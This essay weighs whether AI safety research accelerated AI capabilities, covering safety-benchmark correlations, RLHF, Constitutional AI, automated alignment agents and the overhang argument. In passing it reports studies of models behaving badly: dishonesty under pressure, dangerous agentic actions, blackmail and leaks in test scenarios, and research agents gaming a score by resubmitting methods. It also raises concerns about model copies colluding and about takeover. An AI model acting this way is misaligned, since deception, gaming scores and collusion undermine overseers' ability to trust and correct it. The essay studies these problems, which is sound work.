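Some of the low and negative correlations need careful interpretation. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of about 40 per cent or more, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The three jailbreak benchmarks in the study all had mildly negative correlations, but *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses the data, shows that they rank the models in much the same way, so they are closer to one result than to three. The correlation for WMDP is negative almost by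 definition, because the benchmark scores knowledge as danger.

Ren and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, and that developers shouldn't claim progress on safety from scores that rise with scale anyway. They also urged researchers to focus on problems that larger models will still have. More controversially, they called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research, because plausible verbal arguments had often failed to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

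### What a correlation can't show

A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a benchmark, not that research on the problem made them more capable. Large models avoid more of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA because they learned more facts in pretraining, which they would have done even if TruthfulQA didn't exist. To find out whether a safety method adds capability, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and compare the two. Ren and colleagues instead compared finished models that differed in size, training data and much else.

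"Safetywashing" went beyond its evidence in claiming that many methods for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors, tend to be repackaged ways of improving capability. It based this partly on the high correlations between models' general capability and their scores on GPQA and QuALITY. But GPQA's creators made its questions hard so that researchers could study whether people can get reliable answers from a system more expert than they are. Such an experiment measures how often the human judge reaches the right answer, which the model's own score doesn't show.

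Safety research can speed up AI development even when the property it improves has a low correlation with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, barely correlates with capability, but a company can sell a model more easily if customers can't trick it into embarrassing behaviour, and it can spend the income on a larger model.

The study is better evidence about incentives. A company can train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results from one part of a bias test as a safety result, though the test's creators had included that part only to check ordinary question-answering. They also suspect that academics describe capabilities work as safety to win grants, and that a paper from a well-known safety team counts as safety research whatever it contains. If they are right, some money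 meant for safety pays for capabilities research, which would support the acceleration claim in a way the correlations can't.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole analysis on newer models, but several narrower studies overlap with it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by establishing a model's beliefs and then testing whether it contradicts them under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9 per cent between training compute and honesty. TruthfulQA, which mixes knowledge with honesty, had shown a strongly positive correlation.

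*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions when acting as agents. The correlation between general ability and safety was only about 10 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the most capable models tested, was also among the least safe. The paper measured ability by Chatbot Arena ranking, which Ren and colleagues had examined a year earlier as a benchmark of alignment.

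Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came closest to a repeat. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability by GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60 per cent) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44 per cent). When the team added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation for blackmail and leaks shrank to −16 per cent, though the change could have been due to chance. Models of similar capability from different developers differed in safety, as one would expect if developers' choices matter.

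Their results also show that small samples can mislead. Two safety benchmarks had a strong negative correlation (−64 per cent) among the first seven models, but no correlation among 18. The 2024 study's 26 models are a better sample than seven, but many came from the same few families.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, adds preliminary evidence from several teams that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. So the distinction between knowledge and behaviour has held up fairly well on newer models. Scale has not automatically improved behaviour, so safety researchers still have work to do that is distinct from capabilities research.

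### The balance between safety and capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already proposed a way to distinguish safety gains from capability gains. They used the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that comes as a side effect of safety work. If a researcher improves a model's safety score and its general ability stays the same, the gain for safety is clear. If both rise, the overall effect is uncertain, because a more able model can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage. They therefore asked researchers to measure both effects and aim for a high ratio of safety gained to capability gained, preferably with almost no gain in capability.

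Hendrycks and Mazeika used the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at it, so research aimed only at accuracy tends to improve detection too. But some methods improve detection while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, and Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to develop methods of that kind. They were wary of training models on users' preferences because users prefer smarter models, so the training could also make models more capable.

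Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered the argument that had led Amodei and Irving to want stronger models. They wrote that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities to study them, because the rest of the field will advance them anyway and plenty of neglected problems can be studied now. They responded to laboratories that want to race ahead because their motives are pure by calling it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead.

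The ratio has practical problems. Safety and capability have no common unit, so a researcher who gains ten points on one test and two on the other can't say whether the trade was worth it. The safety score may also mean little. Wang and colleagues found that a program that labelled every record of an agent's behaviour "unsafe" would outscore five of 21 models on R-Judge, a test of recognising risk.

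A deeper objection is that safety and capability can't be separated, because nearly everything that makes a model safer also makes it more useful to someone. An obedient model will help its developer build the next one. Tools for looking inside a model help engineers find faults, and a truthful model gives better answers to everyone, including people with dangerous projects. Ngo concludes in *What just happened?* that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that he has given up trying to save it.

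InstructGPT supports this objection. OpenAI's researchers found that RLHF slightly lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, and they had to adjust the training to limit the drop. InstructGPT could look like exemplary safety research on the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, because it improved the model's behaviour without improving its general ability. Yet its methods went into ChatGPT, the product that started the commercial race. The ratio can detect a method's direct technical effect, but not the commercial effect of making a model worth selling.

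But Ngo's conclusion seems too strong. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen and training a model a hundred times larger are different activities, even if a company can profit from both. The distinction is still useful for comparing projects, but it isn't enough to show that a project is harmless.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI shows how a method developed for safety can also be used to make models more capable. RLHF needed people to compare answers to dangerous or disturbing requests, which was slow and unpleasant work. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles and asked a language model to apply them. The model answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted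 a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

The assistant became less harmful and less evasive, since it tended to explain its objections instead of refusing to discuss the subject. The training did not teach it mathematics or medicine. But the procedure works for any behaviour the principles describe, and helpfulness is as easy to describe as harmlessness. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported that feedback from a model worked about as well as human feedback for training models to summarise and to hold helpful conversations. A method for avoiding harm could therefore also be used to improve ordinary products at low cost.

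Ngo complains instead that Anthropic did not follow RLHF with methods that would let people verify an AI system's work. He says it handed more and more of the checking to AI systems, including writing the tests and searching for bad behaviour, and may no longer be able to tell whether its models deceive it. This is his impression, not a finding. Debate and iterated amplification also relied on AI help, but they were meant to ensure that a person could still follow the result. A person can't tell from a list of principles whether the model applied them correctly.

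### Induction heads

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, seems a better candidate for safety research with no side effects, because it doesn't change the model. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one of its best-known findings, the induction head. This is a small part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

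People designing new models soon used the finding. A transformer compares each word with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs rises steeply with the length of the text. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary, but they were worse at language. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, used a small artificial task based on induction heads to find out why. Existing state-space models did poorly at recalling what had followed an earlier word, so they designed a new layer, H3, that could do it. In 2023 Dao and Albert Gu tested Mamba, an influential successor, on the same kind of task. They trained it on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still succeeded on sequences about 4,000 times as long.

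The route from safety research to capabilities is unusually well documented in this case, although its effect was probably modest. Fu and colleagues also used an older memory test that could have exposed the same weakness. Attention, the transformer's method of comparing words, is still used, and several later models combine it with Mamba's layers. Ngo singles out the early work of Anthropic's interpretability team as real science. The team published on induction heads during that period, and good science about how models work is useful to anyone who builds them.

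### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems start doing alignment research, the overlap between safety and capabilities work could become much larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on such research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project connected with Anthropic. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared results on a forum. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

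The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving one and neglecting another. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

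Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents found something better on all seven faults the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

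The study rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that raised those scores. This is a sensible rule for finding safety training that developers can adopt with little loss of capability, but it is the opposite of the precaution Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

Critics worry more about the research system itself. It reads papers, proposes a training method, writes the code and learns from the score, as a capabilities researcher does. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and leave most of the rest unchanged. Ngo expects work on automated alignment research to speed up AI self-improvement far more than supporters of that work think. He suggests that automated alignment research might well have produced reasoning models if it had existed a few years earlier.

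Chen and colleagues partly support this worry. They expect that serious faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". They also cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and others that automated researchers are dangerous on problems where people can't recognise a mistake. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

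In the project's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered no other faults, but if the approach works more widely, it would shorten one of the stages between training a model and selling it.

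The defence is that companies are automating capabilities research anyway, and alignment will fall behind if people do it by hand. Chen and colleagues built a system around an existing model rather than training a new one to be a better researcher, so their own contribution to capabilities is smaller than feared. Training models specifically to excel at alignment research would be harder to defend.

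### Keeping results private

Some safety researchers withheld their results to try to avoid advancing AI capabilities. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was studying the foundations of intelligent behaviour and feared that understanding them would also help people build AGI. It may have had another motive too, because as Ngo understands it, MIRI had considered building AGI itself.

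Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's policy of holding back research because it would show the field what happens when a research organisation does this. It has shown very little, because outsiders don't know what MIRI held back. The drawbacks are easier to see. Other researchers couldn't correct MIRI's mistakes or build on its results, and donors and possible recruits had to take its progress on trust. MIRI's leaders eventually decided that their technical research had failed. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* announced a shift to policy work and public outreach, which one reader welcomed, arguing that capabilities research had to slow down if alignment research couldn't speed up.

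There is no sign that MIRI delayed AI development by withholding its research. The advances after 2018 came mostly from large neural networks, while MIRI had specialised in mathematical theory. It might have withheld an idea that would have sped up development, but its own disappointment with the research makes this unlikely.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, would be a better example of successful secrecy if the stories about it are true. Some people in AI safety circles have claimed that they knew of the technique well before it was published and kept quiet to avoid speeding up progress. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published it in January 2022, and it raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18 per cent to 57 per cent.

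Private knowledge of this kind is hard to verify afterwards, and the trick was apparently not secret. According to Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did*, a newsletter article and not a strong source, anonymous players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, noticed in July 2020 that characters who explained their steps solved problems more accurately. Word then spread to Twitter, Reddit and LessWrong. If that is right, safety researchers who said nothing were keeping quiet about something anyone could read on a public forum. Academics and companies were slow to use the trick, probably because few of them took the reports seriously.

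Keeping quiet about such a discovery also harms safety. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that a year and a half after GPT-3, researchers were still discovering that a model already in public use could do much more than they had thought. Anyone who knew this and said nothing would have left others, including people trying to assess the model's dangers, to misjudge its abilities. Their silence would also have delayed research on monitoring models through their written reasoning.

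A company that builds models and keeps a discovery private while using it, as OpenAI did with its scaling laws, may slightly slow the field but speed up its own work. To delay the technology, it would also have to avoid using the discovery.

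## What would have happened without the safety researchers

Keeping a discovery private delays a technology only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Similarly, the work that safety researchers did publish or sell could have sped up AI only by the extra time others would have needed to produce it. If a rival would have launched something like ChatGPT six months later, OpenAI's staff brought it forward by six months at most. Estimates of the speed-up range from a few days for one researcher to a few years for the whole field, and all of them are guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

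### How to estimate a speed-up

To estimate a speed-up, we need to know how large the contribution was, how soon someone else would have made it, and how much extra money and talent it drew in.

People often overrate the effect of early progress because they expect it to compound. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a graph to argue that a small bump near the start of an exponential curve brings dangerous AI much closer. A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that the bump wasn't small, since it equalled a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe. He added that compounding makes no difference to when catastrophe would arrive.

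He was right, and the algebra is short. Suppose capability, C, grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt)

If a discovery suddenly multiplies capability by 1 + a, every later level arrives earlier by the same amount:

time gained = ln(1 + a) / k

If capability doubles every year, k is about 0.69, and a discovery that adds 5 per cent to capability brings everything forward by about 26 days. Ten years later, the capability gap between the curves with and without the discovery is about a thousand times larger, which is why such graphs look alarming, but the lead is still 26 days. The lead in time also stays constant on any other curve where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

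The formula fails when a discovery changes the growth rate. If a product leads investors to spend more, for example, the growth rate rises and the time gained can keep increasing. The time gained can also shrink if progress has to wait for something the discovery doesn't speed up, such as the construction of new chip factories.

Christiano applied this kind of reasoning to his own work in a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

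He generally thinks safety research adds little to capabilities because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed things up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the last. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues in response that few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and the market put little pressure on them, so something obvious to one group could go undone for years. It also warns that small accelerations may add up to a large one if every alignment researcher excuses their own. A hundred people with Christiano's influence would have sped up progress by tens of per cent, though the field never had nearly that many.

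### ChatGPT in dollars and weeks

Christiano and Habryka made the most detailed attempt at an estimate in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's essay. Habryka began by guessing that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

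Christiano thought this was far too high. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, let alone increased investment by that much. He said people could make equally large claims for the transformer, GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early caution, and that together these claims would add up to far more than there was to explain. He wanted to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

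Habryka and Christiano had different totals in mind. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, including what large companies spent internally. $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent of that total, and Christiano said he was "probably happy to agree" with an increase of that size. He also withdrew part of his objection about adding up, because when influences are independent, their squares add rather than the influences themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent events that each move it by $10 billion could account for that variation, because √(100 × 10²) = 100.

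Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. If progress were proportional to spending, 2 to 5 per cent more money for a year would bring powerful AI forward by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week for a one-year increase and one to two weeks for a lasting one, presumably because extra money brings diminishing returns. Allowing for other effects, he thought that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks.

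Most of the gap comes from Habryka's assumption that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending did. He counted each dollar as three to five times as important, which brings the simple estimate to roughly three to 13 weeks. He also raised his estimate to account for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

The multiplier is less arbitrary than it looks, because Habryka's total included spending by Tesla and governments, much of which had little to do with general-purpose models. Another participant thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies spent about $50 billion. The $10 billion is 20 per cent of that, so the simple calculation gives about ten weeks without any multiplier. Christiano and Habryka's disagreement was therefore largely about which spending matters for AGI.

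Investment since then has been far larger than $10 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that these four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of 2025. Not all of that is for AI, but if ChatGPT were responsible for even a twentieth of it, that would be $36 billion in a single year. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

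These figures show how large the boom became, but not who started it. Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI was reportedly under negotiation before ChatGPT's release, though it looks like an obvious consequence of it. The Wall Street Journal described the talks as advanced in October 2022, and Microsoft announced the investment, widely reported as $10 billion, in January 2023.

Christiano argued that even without ChatGPT, someone would soon have revealed how good language models had become, probably with GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If investors were waiting only for a convincing demonstration, and GPT-4 would have provided it, ChatGPT brought the whole boom, whatever its eventual size, forward by up to fifteen weeks. Christiano's own premise therefore allows a figure near the top of Habryka's range. Without ChatGPT, the boom could have been delayed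 for longer if OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to developers.

Habryka worried less about the weeks than about the number of companies involved. He feared Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI laboratories and would make regulation harder. Another reader thought the two companies might favour regulation, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that burden their smaller competitors.

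### Who else was close

The 15-week figure assumes that OpenAI still exists and has GPT-4. Without its safety researchers, OpenAI might not have existed or built GPT-4 as early as it did, so we also need to know what its rivals could do.

Google had most of the parts for a chatbot that could follow instructions. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, and in August 2022 the company began letting small groups of Americans try a restricted version of LaMDA. It had also found another way to make models follow instructions. In September 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google presented FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters trained on about 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. They tested it on kinds of tasks excluded from this training, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt.

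A month later, an international group organised by the company Hugging Face released T0, which used the same idea. It matched or beat GPT-3 on most of its tests with a sixteenth as many parameters. Neither project used RLHF or grew out of worry about advanced AI.

But FLAN and T0 mostly learned tasks with short, definite answers, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage. OpenAI's customers usually wanted a longer piece of writing. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 data, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to either model's nearly four times out of five. Instruction tuning alone was therefore a weaker basis for a product like ChatGPT, although a company could have combined it with better examples.

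Meta had fewer doubts about releasing chatbots. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, on a public website in the United States, and journalists soon got it to criticise Mark Zuckerberg. In November Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing. It took down the public demonstration after three days, less than two weeks before ChatGPT came out, because the model produced nonsense that sounded authoritative.

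Character.AI is better evidence that ChatGPT had close competitors. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, left Google in 2021 to found the company, and they opened their chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Neither was known as a safety researcher. The chatbot was free and ran on a large language model, but it was built for talking to invented characters rather than for work, and it didn't start a race.

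By autumn 2022, several companies could build a fluent chatbot. They lacked one useful enough to attract a huge audience and reliable enough to stay online, as well as the willingness to release it. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which suggests that Google's main obstacle had been caution. Without a competitor, Google might have waited much longer, because it was cautious and already had a profitable search engine.

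RLHF may have been harder to replace than the chatbot itself. Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own system for RLHF, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, didn't expect Sparrow's training to succeed, because using reinforcement learning "seemed too easy". *What just happened?* quotes him as later concluding, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." If Hassabis doubted the method while his own team was using it, a company without Irving might have taken some time to try it.

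Safety-minded researchers worked on all three of the leading assistants of 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. This supports Ngo's complaint that the "someone else" who would have done the work was often another safety-minded researcher. He calls the result a "colossal coordination failure". He doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but he expects they thought a rival would do it if they didn't.

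Christiano thought that John Schulman, for example, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and would probably have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman likes to make useful things.

A pact between the three groups would have left Google's other researchers, Meta and Character.AI free to continue. It would probably have delayed development by more than the few weeks in Christiano's estimate, because it would have removed several of the strongest teams at once, but it wouldn't have delayed it by decades. Ngo rejects Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced these models, arguing that computing was getting cheaper for everyone. One of his readers estimated the whole field's effect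 at two to four years at most, because others had been increasing computing power since 2012. The reader gave no calculation, but a limit of about that size seems reasonable because so many of the parts existed elsewhere.

The argument from replacement also applies to benefits. If others would soon have produced the same chatbot, they might also have produced the same improvements in its behaviour. One of Ngo's readers called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to apply the argument only to the harms. Habryka recalled that the people who had defended RLHF research to him hadn't relied mainly on the replacement argument, because they also believed the work might well not happen without them.

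Christiano thought RLHF was bound to come sooner or later, and that doing it early let researchers move on to harder problems. But he conceded that this benefit was smaller than he had hoped. Debate and similar methods worked poorly with GPT-3, and became interesting only with models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He also thought there was a better case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models than for inventing RLHF.

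### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers thought that starting early could be good even if it brought powerful AI closer, because it would use up the overhang of idle computing power. Otherwise, developers could use all of it soon after someone showed what was possible, and AI would become dangerous before anyone had time to study it.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the world's chips limit the size of the largest possible training run, and this limit doubles every year. A run of size 16 produces models useful for studying serious dangers, and a run of size 256 produces a model that could cause a catastrophe. Once an investment boom starts, developers increase their largest run eightfold each year until they reach the limit.

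| Year | Largest run the chips allow | Boom starts in year 0 | Boom starts in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 5 | 128 | 128 | 8 |
| 6 | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| 7 | 512 | 512 | 512 |

With the early boom, developers reach models of size 16 in year 2 and size 256 in year 6, so safety researchers have four years with the most informative models. With the late boom, developers pass through the same range in 16 months. The late boom starts four years later but delays the catastrophic model by only eight months, because developers quickly use the chips that have accumulated.

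Christiano made this argument about RLHF. If researchers had avoided it, he wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He also preferred that training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer already spending heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly. His argument depends on the belief that most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind. Someone who thinks the important work is mathematical theory, which needs no such systems, would rather have the extra eight months.

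A defender of caution, commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, described a case in which closing an overhang would clearly help. In it, we know that AGI is ten years away, and pressing a button would produce five years of progress immediately, followed by a five-year pause. We should press it, because researchers would get five years with much stronger models and AGI wouldn't come any sooner. Real progress doesn't come with such a pause. Other people learn from the stronger models, build on them and invest more.

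The largest difficulty is that a boom also affects the supply of chips. Suppose the early boom in the example makes the limit quadruple each year from year 1 instead of doubling. Developers then reach size 16 halfway through the second year and size 256 two years later. Safety researchers get only eight more months with the informative models than with a late boom, and the catastrophic model arrives more than three years sooner. The capital spending of 2025 and 2026 looks more like this version than the one in which the limit keeps doubling each year.

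Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a potential overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that was supposed to be the danger. Ngo took this as proof that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind, but the argument fails if the people who make it also remove the limit on computing power that it relies on.

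Ngo complains more broadly that safety advocates have found reasons to speed up nearly everything that might limit AI progress. Some worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and others considered starting a European AI project because they liked European values. He calls the remaining limit a "bottleneck of the gaps", meaning whatever they haven't yet decided to work on.

Another difficulty is that AI systems may start to improve their own software so quickly that progress no longer has to wait for more chips. Several safety researchers, including Christiano, take this possibility seriously. Ngo doesn't expect it, but he argues that if it happens, the researchers who sped up AI to use up idle hardware will have brought it closer. One reader replied that self-improvement would still be slower if it began when the world had fewer chips. Another answered that it now seems likely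 to begin while hardware investment is growing fastest, which is close to the worst possible time.

The defenders are right that self-improvement would be slower if it started with fewer chips. But an early start means fewer chips only if it doesn't cause people to build them much faster, and the investment boom makes that hard to believe. Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks most of Christiano's reasons for RLHF have held up well, but even he finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

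### Ngo and Marks on what the work achieved

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects to the flexible reasoning about counterfactuals that people used to justify their work. He doesn't claim to have calculated the harm. He compares someone who speeds up AI for the sake of safety to an investor who buys into what they believe is a stock market bubble and plans to sell before it bursts. Other people are making similar plans, and every purchase makes the bubble bigger. Such reasoning is also why he has given up on the label "alignment research".

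Ngo suggests that researchers should decide as if they were choosing for many people like themselves. He also thinks they should state which beliefs their choices depend on, and say so publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He writes that if Dario Amodei had publicly promised that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities, its staff and supporters could have responded when it did.

Marks replied as someone who might change jobs if the criticism persuaded him. He recognised his own way of working in Christiano's and said he would have made many of the same choices. He agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. He also accepted many of Ngo's examples of safety work that had accelerated investment. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero, and he listed ways the situation could be worse.

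Marks wrote that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, both because they refrain and because safeguards help. People can read and monitor much of the models' reasoning. The models are also useful for tasks with no automatic score, such as investigating how another model behaves. Without this ability, they would be less helpful for safety research.

He also defended starting with RLHF, the simpler method, before trying debate. If researchers had skipped RLHF and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or the model had merely benefited from human judgements. He thinks some commercial benefit is unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures to do what people want.

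Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than he expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Luck is a fair explanation for why the models' reasoning is readable. OpenAI didn't enlarge GPT-2 to make its successors' written thoughts available for monitoring, although some people at DeepMind argued early on that language models would be safer than other systems. The models' restraint owes more to deliberate safety work, since Anthropic and others trained for it directly.

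Companies would have needed some of that restraint anyway to sell their models. One reader argued that companies will eventually fix any problem visible enough to hurt business, and that fixing it early gives the world no more time to benefit from the solution. The reader concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that companies can't yet see. Another reader objected that early progress still helps when a problem is obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to stop until someone has solved it.

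Marks hopes more broadly to develop AI in stages. Each generation must not take over and must help people ensure that the next one doesn't either. Small improvements are valuable under this plan because a slightly more honest model gives slightly better help with its successor. Ngo answered that nobody has a reliable way to tell how close a model is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. Copies of the same model might also cooperate with one another more easily than people expect.

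They then compared AI companies to countries preparing for the First World War. Ngo thought those countries' leaders had probably given reasons that each seemed sensible but were disastrous together. Marks suggested that some safety researchers were more like medics, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help their army. Ngo liked the comparison to engineers. He wrote that if more accurate weapons attracted huge investment and peace campaigners kept joining arms firms to improve them, the peace movement could no longer tell its sincere members from people making excuses.

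Marks proposed testing his own work by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to read it. If so, its main effect couldn't be to help Anthropic win. He admitted that he had been publishing less, partly because some results revealed how Anthropic trains its models or made those models more valuable. Ngo said he would expect a weapons engineer to have the same difficulty.

Marks and Ngo ended up agreeing on more than their opening positions suggested. Marks said that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and recommended independent evaluators, government institutes or companies' safety teams instead. He wouldn't publicly disown the label "AI safety", because he tries to keep out of disputes between groups. Ngo replied that he cared less about the label than about whether people's reasoning was easy to corrupt.

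Marks works for Anthropic and has an obvious interest in the answer, and Ngo acknowledges that he had one too when he was at OpenAI. But Marks's central point doesn't depend on his motives. Showing that safety work led to models being developed sooner doesn't show that it did more harm than good, and *What just happened?* offers no full account of the benefits. Ngo says he can't reliably give one. His argument that the field reasoned badly is therefore stronger than any he could make about how much damage it did.

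### No safety field, or a better one

Other readers pointed out that people who call the safety field harmful may be comparing it with different alternatives. One reader compared it with having no safety field at all. Without safety researchers, alignment would probably be worse at any given level of capability, because few others would have worked on it. But this comparison leaves out when each level is reached. The field may have made each generation of models safer and also made it arrive sooner.

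Another reader agreed that the field had probably done better than nothing, but compared it with the obvious alternative, in which its members refused to do capabilities work. Most of Anthropic's safety-minded staff could then have worked on alignment, at independent organisations or in larger safety teams at other companies. The first reader replied that any group would achieve more of one goal by abandoning its others. For example, effective altruists haven't harmed animals by spending some of their time on AI, even though spending all of it on animal welfare would have helped animals more.

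That reply works only if the field's members were open about their other goals. They had said they would advance alignment more than capabilities, and the second reader found it suspicious that their plans increasingly involved gaining power for themselves.

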